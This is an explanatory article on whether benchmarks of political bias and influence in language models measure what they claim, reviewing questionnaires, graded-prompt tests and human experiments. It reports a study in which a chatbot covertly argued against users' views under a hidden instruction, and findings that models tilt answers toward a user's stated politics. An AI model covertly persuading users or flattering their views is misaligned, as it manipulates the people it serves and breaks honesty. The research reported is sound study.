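# Validity and interpretation of benchmarks that measure political influence in language models

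## What do benchmarks of political bias and influence measure?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them about taxes, abortion and immigration, and some worry that the answers may favour one party or ideology. Another worry is that talking to a model may change people's political views, whether or not its answers look slanted. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and AI companies now tune their models against tests of neutrality, as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

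*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. In a political benchmark, the phenomenon might be a slant towards one party, the task a few hundred requests about policy, and the metric a score for each reply.

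Psychologists use the word "construct" for something a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Political slant is a construct, because researchers can only infer it from a model's answers. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct the test's makers say it measures.

### Bias and influence

Political bias here means a systematic slant in a model's output towards a party, an ideology or one side of an issue. Political influence means the change in people's political views that using a model causes. Researchers can measure bias from the model's output alone, but to measure influence they also need to study the people who read that output.

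Political bias and influence can occur separately. In a hypothetical example, a town is about to vote on closing its centre to cars. A chatbot with no detectable bias gives residents the arguments for and against, at equal length and with equally good evidence, and recommends nothing. Most residents had not known that the plan doubles the bus service, so the chatbot has a large influence, raising average support from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale. A second, heavily biased chatbot attacks the plan and leaves out every argument in its favour. Opponents already agreed with all of it, and supporters notice the hostility and stop reading, so it has no influence and average support stays at 4.

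A chatbot similar to the second one has been tested. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. After eight weeks, those users' views had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, which is about a thirtieth of the typical spread of people's answers around the average. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view moved views by 0.36 standard deviations. The hidden slant had little effect partly because users seldom encountered it, and 40% of those with the altered chatbot never saw it mention basic income.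 The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive slanted text is once somebody reads it. It does show that a deliberate slant in a model's instructions can have almost no effect on users' views.

A chatbot's political slant may influence people less when they recognise it, because readers discount sources they distrust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a strong warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's own party made it 28% less successful at talking people out of misconceptions.

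### Three families of test

The oldest approach is to ask the model whether it agrees with statements from an opinion survey or a popular quiz such as the Political Compass Test. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) converts such answers into a score from −1 for a consistent left-wing slant to +1 for a consistent right-wing one.

A second family of benchmarks imitates users' requests, and a person or another model grades the replies against a rubric. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. The grader checks for even-handedness, meaning that both requests get equally helpful and well-supported answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, some neutral and some angrily partisan, and scores each answer for bias from 0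 to 1.

The third family consists of experiments on people. Researchers ask participants for their views, have them talk to a model, and ask again. Examples include the basic-income study and the benchmark in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026).

Questionnaires and graded prompts measure a model's political bias, but only experiments on people measure its influence. Using a slant score to estimate a model's effect on voters would avoid the much higher cost of those experiments, but it requires separate evidence that the score predicts the effect.

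A bias score covers only the kinds of request that the benchmark tests. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. They first forced each model to pick a side, then asked it to argue for one side or the other. All six argued either side at close to full strength, almost regardless of their own pick, so they would pass a test built on requests for one-sided arguments. The researchers then described a user who leaned one way on a policy question and wanted help thinking it through. Three models largely followed the user's lean, one pushed towards its own pick, and two reached no verdict in roughly 88% of their replies.

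### Terms for judging a measurement

Suppose support for a carbon tax rises by three points among people who discussed it with a chatbot, in a week when floods filled the news. The floods may have caused the rise. To account for this, researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group and count only the difference between the groups as the model's effect. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat with the same models about travel. Those participants lived through the same week and also spent time with a chatbot, so neither the news nor chatting with a model can in itself explain a difference between the groups.

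Any such difference is an estimate from a limited sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Velez and colleagues report an interval of 0.305 to 0.412 standard deviations for the open conversation about basic income, and of almost exactly zero to 0.069 for the hidden campaign. The open conversation therefore clearly had an effect, while the result for the hidden campaign is consistent with anything from almost no effect to one about a fifth as large.

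Many papers report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect were zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The hidden campaign's effect had a p-value of 0.025 in a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the expected direction, so it can be significant even though its interval touches zero.

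**Reliability** is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 grade the same pairs of answers for even-handedness, the two models agreed 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Changing the wording of a test is a harder check on reliability. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that reminding a model that it was completing a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre, so a score from a single phrasing may partly reflect the phrasing. High reliability does not make a test valid, because two graders with the same blind spot will agree on the same wrong score.

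**Correlation.** The correlation coefficient, r, is a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how closely two sets of values rise and fall together in a straight line. Suppose two tests score the same four models from −1 (left) to +1 (right):

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 4 | −0.2 | +0.7 |

For each model, take the distance of its score from the average on test A, and multiply it by the same distance on test B. Add up the products. Then square the distances on each test, add them up separately, multiply the two totals and take the square root. Dividing the first result by the second gives r:

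r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two scores of model i, x̄ and ȳ are the average scores on the two tests, and Σ means "add up over all models". The averages are −0.5 and +0.4, the products add up to 0.16, and the squared distances add up to 0.20 on each test. So r = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

That is a strong correlation, yet test A places every model on the left and test B places every model on the right. The formula subtracts each test's own average, so r does not depend on where zero lies or how large the scores are. Random error in either set of scores also tends to pull r towards zero, an effect called attenuation, so a weak correlation may come from poor measurement of two things that are in fact closely related.

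**Convergent validity.** Different tests that claim to measure the same construct should agree. If a questionnaire puts one model to the left of another, a test in which both write essays about immigration should usually do the same. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for such agreement in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks of many kinds. Among the bias benchmarks, the correlations between model rankings varied widely and were often near zero or negative. These benchmarks include tests of racial and gender stereotypes, so the finding suggests that political tests may also disagree but doesn't establish it. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement can also mean that "bias" covers several different things.

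A test should also agree less with tests of other things than with tests of the same thing, a requirement called discriminant validity. BBQ, a popular bias test, failed this requirement when scored by accuracy, because its results agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the score is the same in either case.

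**Criterion validity** is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome that matters, here a change in people's views. A slant score would have it if models that scored further left also moved their users further left. For the two chatbots in the car-ban example, the score would fail to predict the change in users' views even if it measured the chatbots' slant perfectly.

### Why there is no answer key

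AI benchmarks of all kinds often lack evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't show whether the political tests from Anthropic and OpenAI would do better or worse.

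Mathematics tests also have validity problems. GSM8K, for example, requires reading comprehension as well as arithmetic, and some models have probably seen its questions in training. But the answers to its arithmetic are undisputed, whereas social concepts have no established ground truth. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tend to respond by taking a quantity that is convenient to compute and naming it after the concept. The paper is about numerical representations of text, but the same temptation exists with political scores. A test of slant needs a point that counts as no slant, and somebody has to choose it. OpenAI took its ideal from its own rulebook for model behaviour and wrote reference answers to illustrate it. Those answers do not score exactly zero under its strict rubric.

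Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that full neutrality, in the sense of favouring no political viewpoint over others, cannot be achieved. The ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it favours some outlooks over others. A moderate answer is not neutral, because moderation is also a political position. Silence is not neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is stronger. Nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. In practice, people with views of their own also supply the training data and feedback, and a model that is neutral on average may still slant a particular answer by chance.

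Better training might reduce the practical obstacles, but the point about the middle will still hold. It applies to any questionnaire whose users treat zero as the ideal score, because models with moderate opinions then score best. Fisher and colleagues allow an exception for a narrower neutrality, which may be possible for people who accept its underlying values. This kind of neutrality avoids justifying political principles by claiming that one way of life is superior. They also follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so one model can be more neutral than another.

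Some of the eight proposed partial substitutes for neutrality conflict. "Uniform neutrality" gives every user the same answer, while "reflective neutrality" gives each user a model that shares the user's leaning. The three models that followed the user's lean in the experiment by Pradhan and colleagues come close to reflective neutrality but violate uniform neutrality. OpenAI's grader would probably mark them down, since amplifying the user's political stance is one of its five forms of bias. Refusing to answer is another of the eight substitutes, yet Anthropic treats refusals as a possible sign of bias. The same behaviour can therefore score well or badly depending on which ideal the benchmark's makers prefer, and that preference is a political judgement.

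Stray and colleagues try to let the public judge which answers are neutral. They note that nobody has argued that the zero point of a political test, or the average of public opinion, is neutral. They define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal, which a survey can test. When 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues, every issue had at least one answer that both sides approved of at high rates. Defining neutrality this way is still a choice, though, and an answer might please both sides by leaving out a fact that one of them dislikes.

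This difficulty is greater for influence, because zero influence is not even an obvious candidate for the ideal. The residents who learned about the bus service and changed their minds were arguably better informed than before. A benchmark that grades shifts in opinion as good or bad therefore needs a normative standard for what counts as good influence.

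## Do political questionnaires give valid scores for language models?

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz that has been public since 2001, and researchers have given it to language models in dozens of variations. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test gives two scores from −10 to +10, an economic score that runs from left to right and a social score that runs from libertarian to authoritarian.

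### How 62 answers become two scores

The quiz's publisher keeps the scoring rule secret. For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, researchers worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the quiz's website and finding weights that reproduce the returned scores almost exactly. Eighteen propositions count only towards the economic score and 43 only towards the social score. One, about whether free markets need restrictions on monopolies, counts towards neither.

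Each possible answer to a proposition carries a weight. To score a respondent, add up the weights of the chosen answers on each axis and rescale the sums. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use this rescaling:

economic score = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

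When GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was tested in English, the economic weights for its answers added up to about −48.25. Dividing by 8 gives −6.03, and adding 0.38 gives a score of −5.65, well to the left.

Few of the propositions are economic, so each one has a larger effect on its score. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points for a social proposition. Answering habits with no political content can also produce a political score. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks firmly authoritarian.

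Anyone who reads −5.65 as a fact about GPT-3.5 assumes that the score would stay about the same if the questions were reworded, that the model would lean the same way when writing freely, and that the score depends only on political content.

### Paraphrases, essays and languages

Much of the current criticism goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), which found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models tested in the paper never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 argued both sides. A forced score therefore reflects choices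 that many of these models would not otherwise have made.

Röttger and colleagues then took two models that usually chose an answer when forced to, and worded the opening question in ten different ways. When the question asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. Such differences were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's own chart for the 2020 election. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions.

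The researchers tested whether the scores carried over to ordinary writing by asking the same two models for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its own prose. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This one-sided pattern suggests that the format encouraged agreement or disagreement regardless of what the proposition said.

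These models date from 2023, and Röttger and colleagues thought later ones might be steadier. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, sampling 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order for each set-up. Switching among 14 languages often shifted a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is modest on a 20-point scale, and the larger models still leaned left and libertarian on average. Some instructions had much bigger effects. One told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this instruction moved their social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end.

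A score near zero can mean that a model is barely responding to the propositions, rather than that it is moderate. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to zero, and its individual answers pointed left or right no more consistently than coin flips would. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of the economic answers pointed left.

The order of models is less stable than the general direction of their scores. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and the axis. Some of those pairs were nearly tied in English, but GPT-3.5's economic score went from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French. The official translations are probably not the main cause, because new machine translations produced very similar shifts. The size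 of the problem may depend on the questionnaire, though. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and others that used statements from voting-advice tools in five Western European languages and found very few differences.

### When the wording takes a side

Some wording effects have a political direction, so researchers can't rely on averaging them away by asking each question in many forms. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten disputed topics in paired versions that used different political vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Answers shifted toward the side whose vocabulary the question used, with an average difference of 0.74 points between versions on a five-point scale. Building a political assumption into the question, such as that immigration strains public services,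 made a larger difference of 1.14 points. Part of that larger difference may reflect agreement with the assumption rather than a change of position on policy.

Swapping the loaded terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for the three closed models. The closed models differed widely. In the multiple-choice format, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Some newer models are evidently robust to loaded terms, but not all are.

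A questionnaire can balance its wording, but a user who says "illegal immigrants" will probably say it every time. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also told the models whether the user was liberal or conservative, and the answers moved towards the user's side in every model they could analyse. The gap between the answers for liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points. A model could therefore score zero on a balanced test and still lean towards each user's politics.

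### Fine-tuning on neutral text

It is harder to test whether the score responds only to political content. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) approached the problem by fine-tuning four fairly small open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts.

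They first varied three text-generation settings: the amount of randomness, the number of candidate words, and the number of possible continuations compared. Only the last setting significantly affected the Political Compass scores, and only in Falcon. None of the settings significantly affected scores on 8 Values, a similar quiz that gives four scores. Prompt wording affected every 8 Values score in every model and strongly affected the Political Compass scores, especially on the economic axis.

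Next, the researchers fine-tuned each model for four kinds of task: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. For each task they used one dataset of political text and one of neutral text. Including the original, there were nine versions of each model, and together the versions of all the models completed 2,693 Political Compass tests. If the scores track political slant, fine-tuning on political text should sometimes change them, and fine-tuning on neutral text rarely should. The table shows how many of the 16 combinations of model and task had a score significantly different from the original model's.

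| Fine-tuning text | Social score moved | Economic score moved |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Political | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Neutral text moved the scores at least as often as political text did. This is the most damaging finding against the test. Researchers can average over wordings and limit their claims to one format, but better sampling cannot fix this problem. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on mathematics solutions and the economic score falls from −2 to −4. However many times the company repeated the test, it would not know whether the model had moved left or the score had only reacted to the extra training. The test would lack discriminant validity, as BBQ did when its bias scores followed reasoning ability.

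The experiment allows a milder interpretation. The table counts significant shifts but not their size or direction, so political text may still have had a more predictable effect than neutral text. Neutral fine-tuning might also actually change a model's political behaviour. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, including those against political campaigning. Kamal and colleagues measured the outcome only with the two quizzes, so their results cannot show whether the fine-tuned models also wrote differently about politics. If the models did, the score changes may have reflected a real change in behaviour.

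### Better questions

Faulborn and colleagues try to improve the questionnaire. They object that the Political Compass Test has little documentation of how its makers developed and tested it. Some propositions are loaded, and others seem irrelevant, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things." They instead used statements on political leaning from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They also had GPT-4 write a reversed version of each statement, so that agreeing with it supports the opposite side.

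Their score starts with the left-wing statements and the right-wing statements separately:

Bias(side) = share of answers that agree − share of answers that disagree

Total bias = [Bias(right) − Bias(left)] / 2

A model that agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a bias of +0.5 on those statements. If it agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its bias on those is −0.2. Its total is then (−0.2 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.35, a moderate left-wing slant. A model that agreed with everything would get +1 on both sets and a total of zero, so a habit of agreeing cancels out, unlike on the Political Compass.

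Faulborn and colleagues applied this formula to both questionnaires, using 30 prompt variants and 11 models. GPT-3.5 looked more biased on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey. The two questionnaires' rankings of the models agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.6 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so roughly one pair of models in five was ordered differently on cultural issues and one in seven on economic ones.

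Better questions did not eliminate the sensitivity to prompts. For base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, the opening phrase could determine whether a model scored as left-wing or right-wing. The World Values Survey's reputation is also based on its use with human respondents, which doesn't guarantee that it works for language models.

### Item response theory

Wachter and colleagues change the scoring instead. Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates a respondent's hidden position from questions of unequal weight. Its basic equation gives the probability P of a particular response to question i:

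P = exp[αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)] / (1 + exp[αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)])

Here θ is the respondent's hidden position, and βᵢ is the position at which the response becomes as likely as not. The weight αᵢ expresses how sharply the question separates respondents on either side of that point. (Wachter and colleagues print a minus sign in the denominator, but the standard equation has a plus.)

Two questions might both have β = 1, with α = 2 for the first and α = 0.5 for the second. A model at θ = 1 has a 50% chance of giving the response to either question. For a model at θ = 2, the chance rises to 88% on the first question but only to 62% on the second. The answer to the first question therefore provides more information about the model's position, so it counts for more in the estimate.

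The method handles refusals separately, in the first of two stages. In that stage, the equation models whether the language model fails to take a position, and θ measures its tendency to avoid one. The second stage uses only the answers that take a position, on the usual four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and estimates a new θ for the model's left-right position. An extended version of the equation allows the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" to vary by question.

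To calibrate the scale, Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and compared them with the originals on 105 statements. The original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.55% of its answers and the original Llama in 55.02%, while both slanted versions of GPT-3.5 did so in less than 2%. When the original models took positions, they scored between their left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated bias by forcing models to choose.

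The point about refusals is convincing, but the left–right estimates are much weaker. GPT-3.5's position is estimated from about one answer in thirteen. A model that scores between two deliberately slanted models isn't necessarily neutral, because the midpoint depends on how far each one was pushed. The question weights come from repeated answers by only six models, and Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study. The equation also assumes that a model has one stable position, which the experiments on wording call into doubt.

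### A lean that keeps turning up

Defenders of these questionnaires can accept that individual scores are noisy but point out that the scores often lean the same way. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its use of the Political Compass by citing David Rozado's work, in which models leaned in a consistent direction across many tests. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties, and found that models, especially larger ones, sided more with left-leaning parties.

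Even the critics' own data show this lean. Röttger and colleagues tested two models with ten phrasings of the test, and both stayed left-wing and libertarian under all ten. All five models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested stayed on the economic left in all three languages, and Faulborn and colleagues found no model that was clearly right-wing. Random answers cannot explain this, because on average they land at the centre of the compass. *Navigating the digital spectrum* also rotated the options and their labels so that a bias towards one position or label would average out to zero, and the larger models still leaned left.

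This is good evidence that many models, when pressed to choose, pick left-wing and libertarian answers more often than others. It is weaker evidence about anything else, because most of these tests share a format that could bias their results in the same direction. OpinionQA, a benchmark built from opinion polls, is also multiple-choice. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) adds that models may recognise a closed question as a test item. When Röttger and colleagues switched from multiple choice to essays, about two thirds of the changed answers on economic propositions moved to the right. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.58 between multiple-choice and written answers in their seven open models. The two answers were on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases.

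The shared lean also does little to support the claims people most often want to make, such as that one model is further left than another or that an update moved a model two points towards the centre. Rephrasing the questions, asking them in another language or fine-tuning the model on something unrelated can produce differences about as large. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, limited to the setting of the test. For example, a company that wants to know whether its model slants essays about immigration would do better to ask it for such essays, using prompts worded as its users would word them.

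## Why do tests with realistic prompts disagree about the same models?

Tests that ask for essays, speeches and explanations avoid the forced choices of a questionnaire, but their results also conflict. In June 2026 the Washington Post reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions. In September, researchers in Sweden reported that OpenAI's model wrote neutral or balanced text more often than any of its five competitors. Most of this gap comes from what the testers asked the models to write and what they counted as balanced.

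### OpenAI's five forms of bias

OpenAI built its October 2025 test around 100 topics, taken from US party platforms and cultural disputes such as parenting and gender roles. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

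The model under test answers all 500 or so questions. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, then checks each answer for five forms of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's own words in scare quotes
- echoing and amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer
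- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The grader combines these into one score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI's newest models at the time, GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking, scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The worst-case scores for the older o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones. When bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, one-sided coverage or amplification.

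The scale has no natural unit, so a score of 0.138 means little unless it is compared with another score from the same grader. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Because "all responses" includes recipes and computer code, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

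### Anthropic's pairs of opposing requests

Anthropic published its test a month later. Its 1,350 pairs of prompts cover 150 topics, with nine types of task for each. One pair has a request about Democratic healthcare policies and another about Republican ones. Other tasks call for stories, jokes or a review of the evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the replies on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, on which a model scores low if it defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in bullet points. The second, "opposing perspectives", is the share of replies that acknowledge the other side, for example with a sentence that begins "however". The third is the share of requests the model refuses.

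In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of replies, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Grok 4. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

The gap between GPT-5 and the Claude models is hard to interpret because Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt but ran GPT-5 without one. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, and Claude's told it to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can appreciably change the result, so the 89% may not describe how GPT-5 behaved in ChatGPT.

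The paired design also measures something narrower than political slant. A model could write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage, yet favour raising it whenever a user asks an open question about low pay. A test would need to include open questions to detect that lean.

### Can the graders be trusted?

Both companies use one of their own models as the grader in tests that compare their own models, so Anthropic repeated part of its test with other graders. In that check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time.

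A high rate of agreement is easier to reach when most pairs pass. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of pairs, which is close to the average score in Anthropic's results, but choose them at random. They will both pass 81% of the pairs and both fail 1%, so they agree 82% of the time without reading anything. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

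If observed agreement is 92% and agreement expected by chance is 82%, kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. The true figure depends on how many pairs each grader passed, but 92% clearly overstates how much the two models' judgements agree beyond chance.

Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave to the models. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the correlation was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. If each of the six models contributed one score, the 0.86 rests on only six points. The usual way to find its confidence interval is to convert r to a quantity whose error is roughly normal:

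z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.86, Fisher's z is 1.293. With n = 6, the standard error is 0.577, so the 95% interval for z is 1.293 ± 1.96 × 0.577, or 0.162 to 2.425. This converts back to a correlation between about 0.16 and 0.98, so the two graders might rank models almost identically or barely agree.

The correlation also depends mostly on whether both graders put Llama 4 last. In Anthropic's main results, Llama 4 scores so far below the other models that it accounts for 79% of the total squared distance from the average score. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that the graders would agree on whether GPT-5 is less even-handed than Claude.

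Llama 4 was also the model the graders disagreed about most. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix* describes a rerun on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader and a manual review of the discrepancies. GPT-5 sometimes passed two kinds of pairs that Claude failed. In the first, one reply was polite and neutral but never did the task. For instance, one user might get a full argument for stricter gun laws, while another who wants the opposite case is told only that the issue is complex and people disagree. In the second, both replies were helpful but one was clearly better argued.

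Part of the discrepancy may be technical. Claude's grades come from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, whereas GPT-5's come from the words it writes, so Anthropic could not set exactly the same threshold for both. But the examples suggest that the graders also applied different standards of even-handedness, with Claude's closer to Anthropic's written definition, which requires similar depth and evidence. Running the test again would not resolve the disagreement, because each grader could apply the same standard as before.

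Even perfect agreement among judges would show only that their scores are reliable, not that they are valid. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had three models from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic judge political role-play on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. They scored a left-wing control text at +50.1 on average and a right-wing one at −62.3. But they scored a control text that was meant to be balanced at +15.5, with little variation. Either the judges share a bias or the text wasn't quite balanced, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

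Checking validity requires a standard outside the graders, such as ratings from readers of different parties. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes this approach in its account of research on perceived slant. Human raters will probably agree with each other less than models do, but some of their disagreement may be political, and a grader that removes it is not necessarily more accurate.

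### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, The Washington Post gave six models political questions written by researchers and asked for 30-word answers. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

OpenAI's model gave only the left-leaning side in 80% of its answers, only the right-leaning side in 3% and both in 17%. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies this model as GPT-5.5. Claude gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers and both in the rest. Gemini gave both sides in 93%. Grok gave only the left-leaning side in 40%, only the right-leaning side in 33% and both in 27%.

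Mediaite calls Gemini and Grok the most balanced, but Gemini usually put both sides in the same answer, while Grok usually took one side and its choices nearly cancelled out across the test. Someone who asks Grok a single question will probably see only one side.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeated the experiment while removing its restrictions one at a time. The table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

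| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

With the Post's full instructions, the rerun roughly reproduced the published figures. But removing instructions that had no political content cut GPT-5.5's one-sided answers by more than half. The 30-word limit had the largest effect, since it left little room for a second side. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title also seemed to matter, perhaps because "essay" suggests arguing a case, but that difference was within the margin of error.

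The last row is more debatable because it changes the questions, not just the conditions. It includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Excluding it is reasonable if most Republicans also oppose conquest, because a model's opposition would then be little evidence of a left-wing slant.

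Some slant remained in the rerun. Two newer models scored the answers more strictly and rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's as showing at least some preference for the left. An answer can present both sides and still favour one, but the Post's three categories could not record this.

The Post's sample was also small, with 30 questions for each of the six models. Grok appeared to lean left because it gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones.

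### IssueBench and the Swedish election

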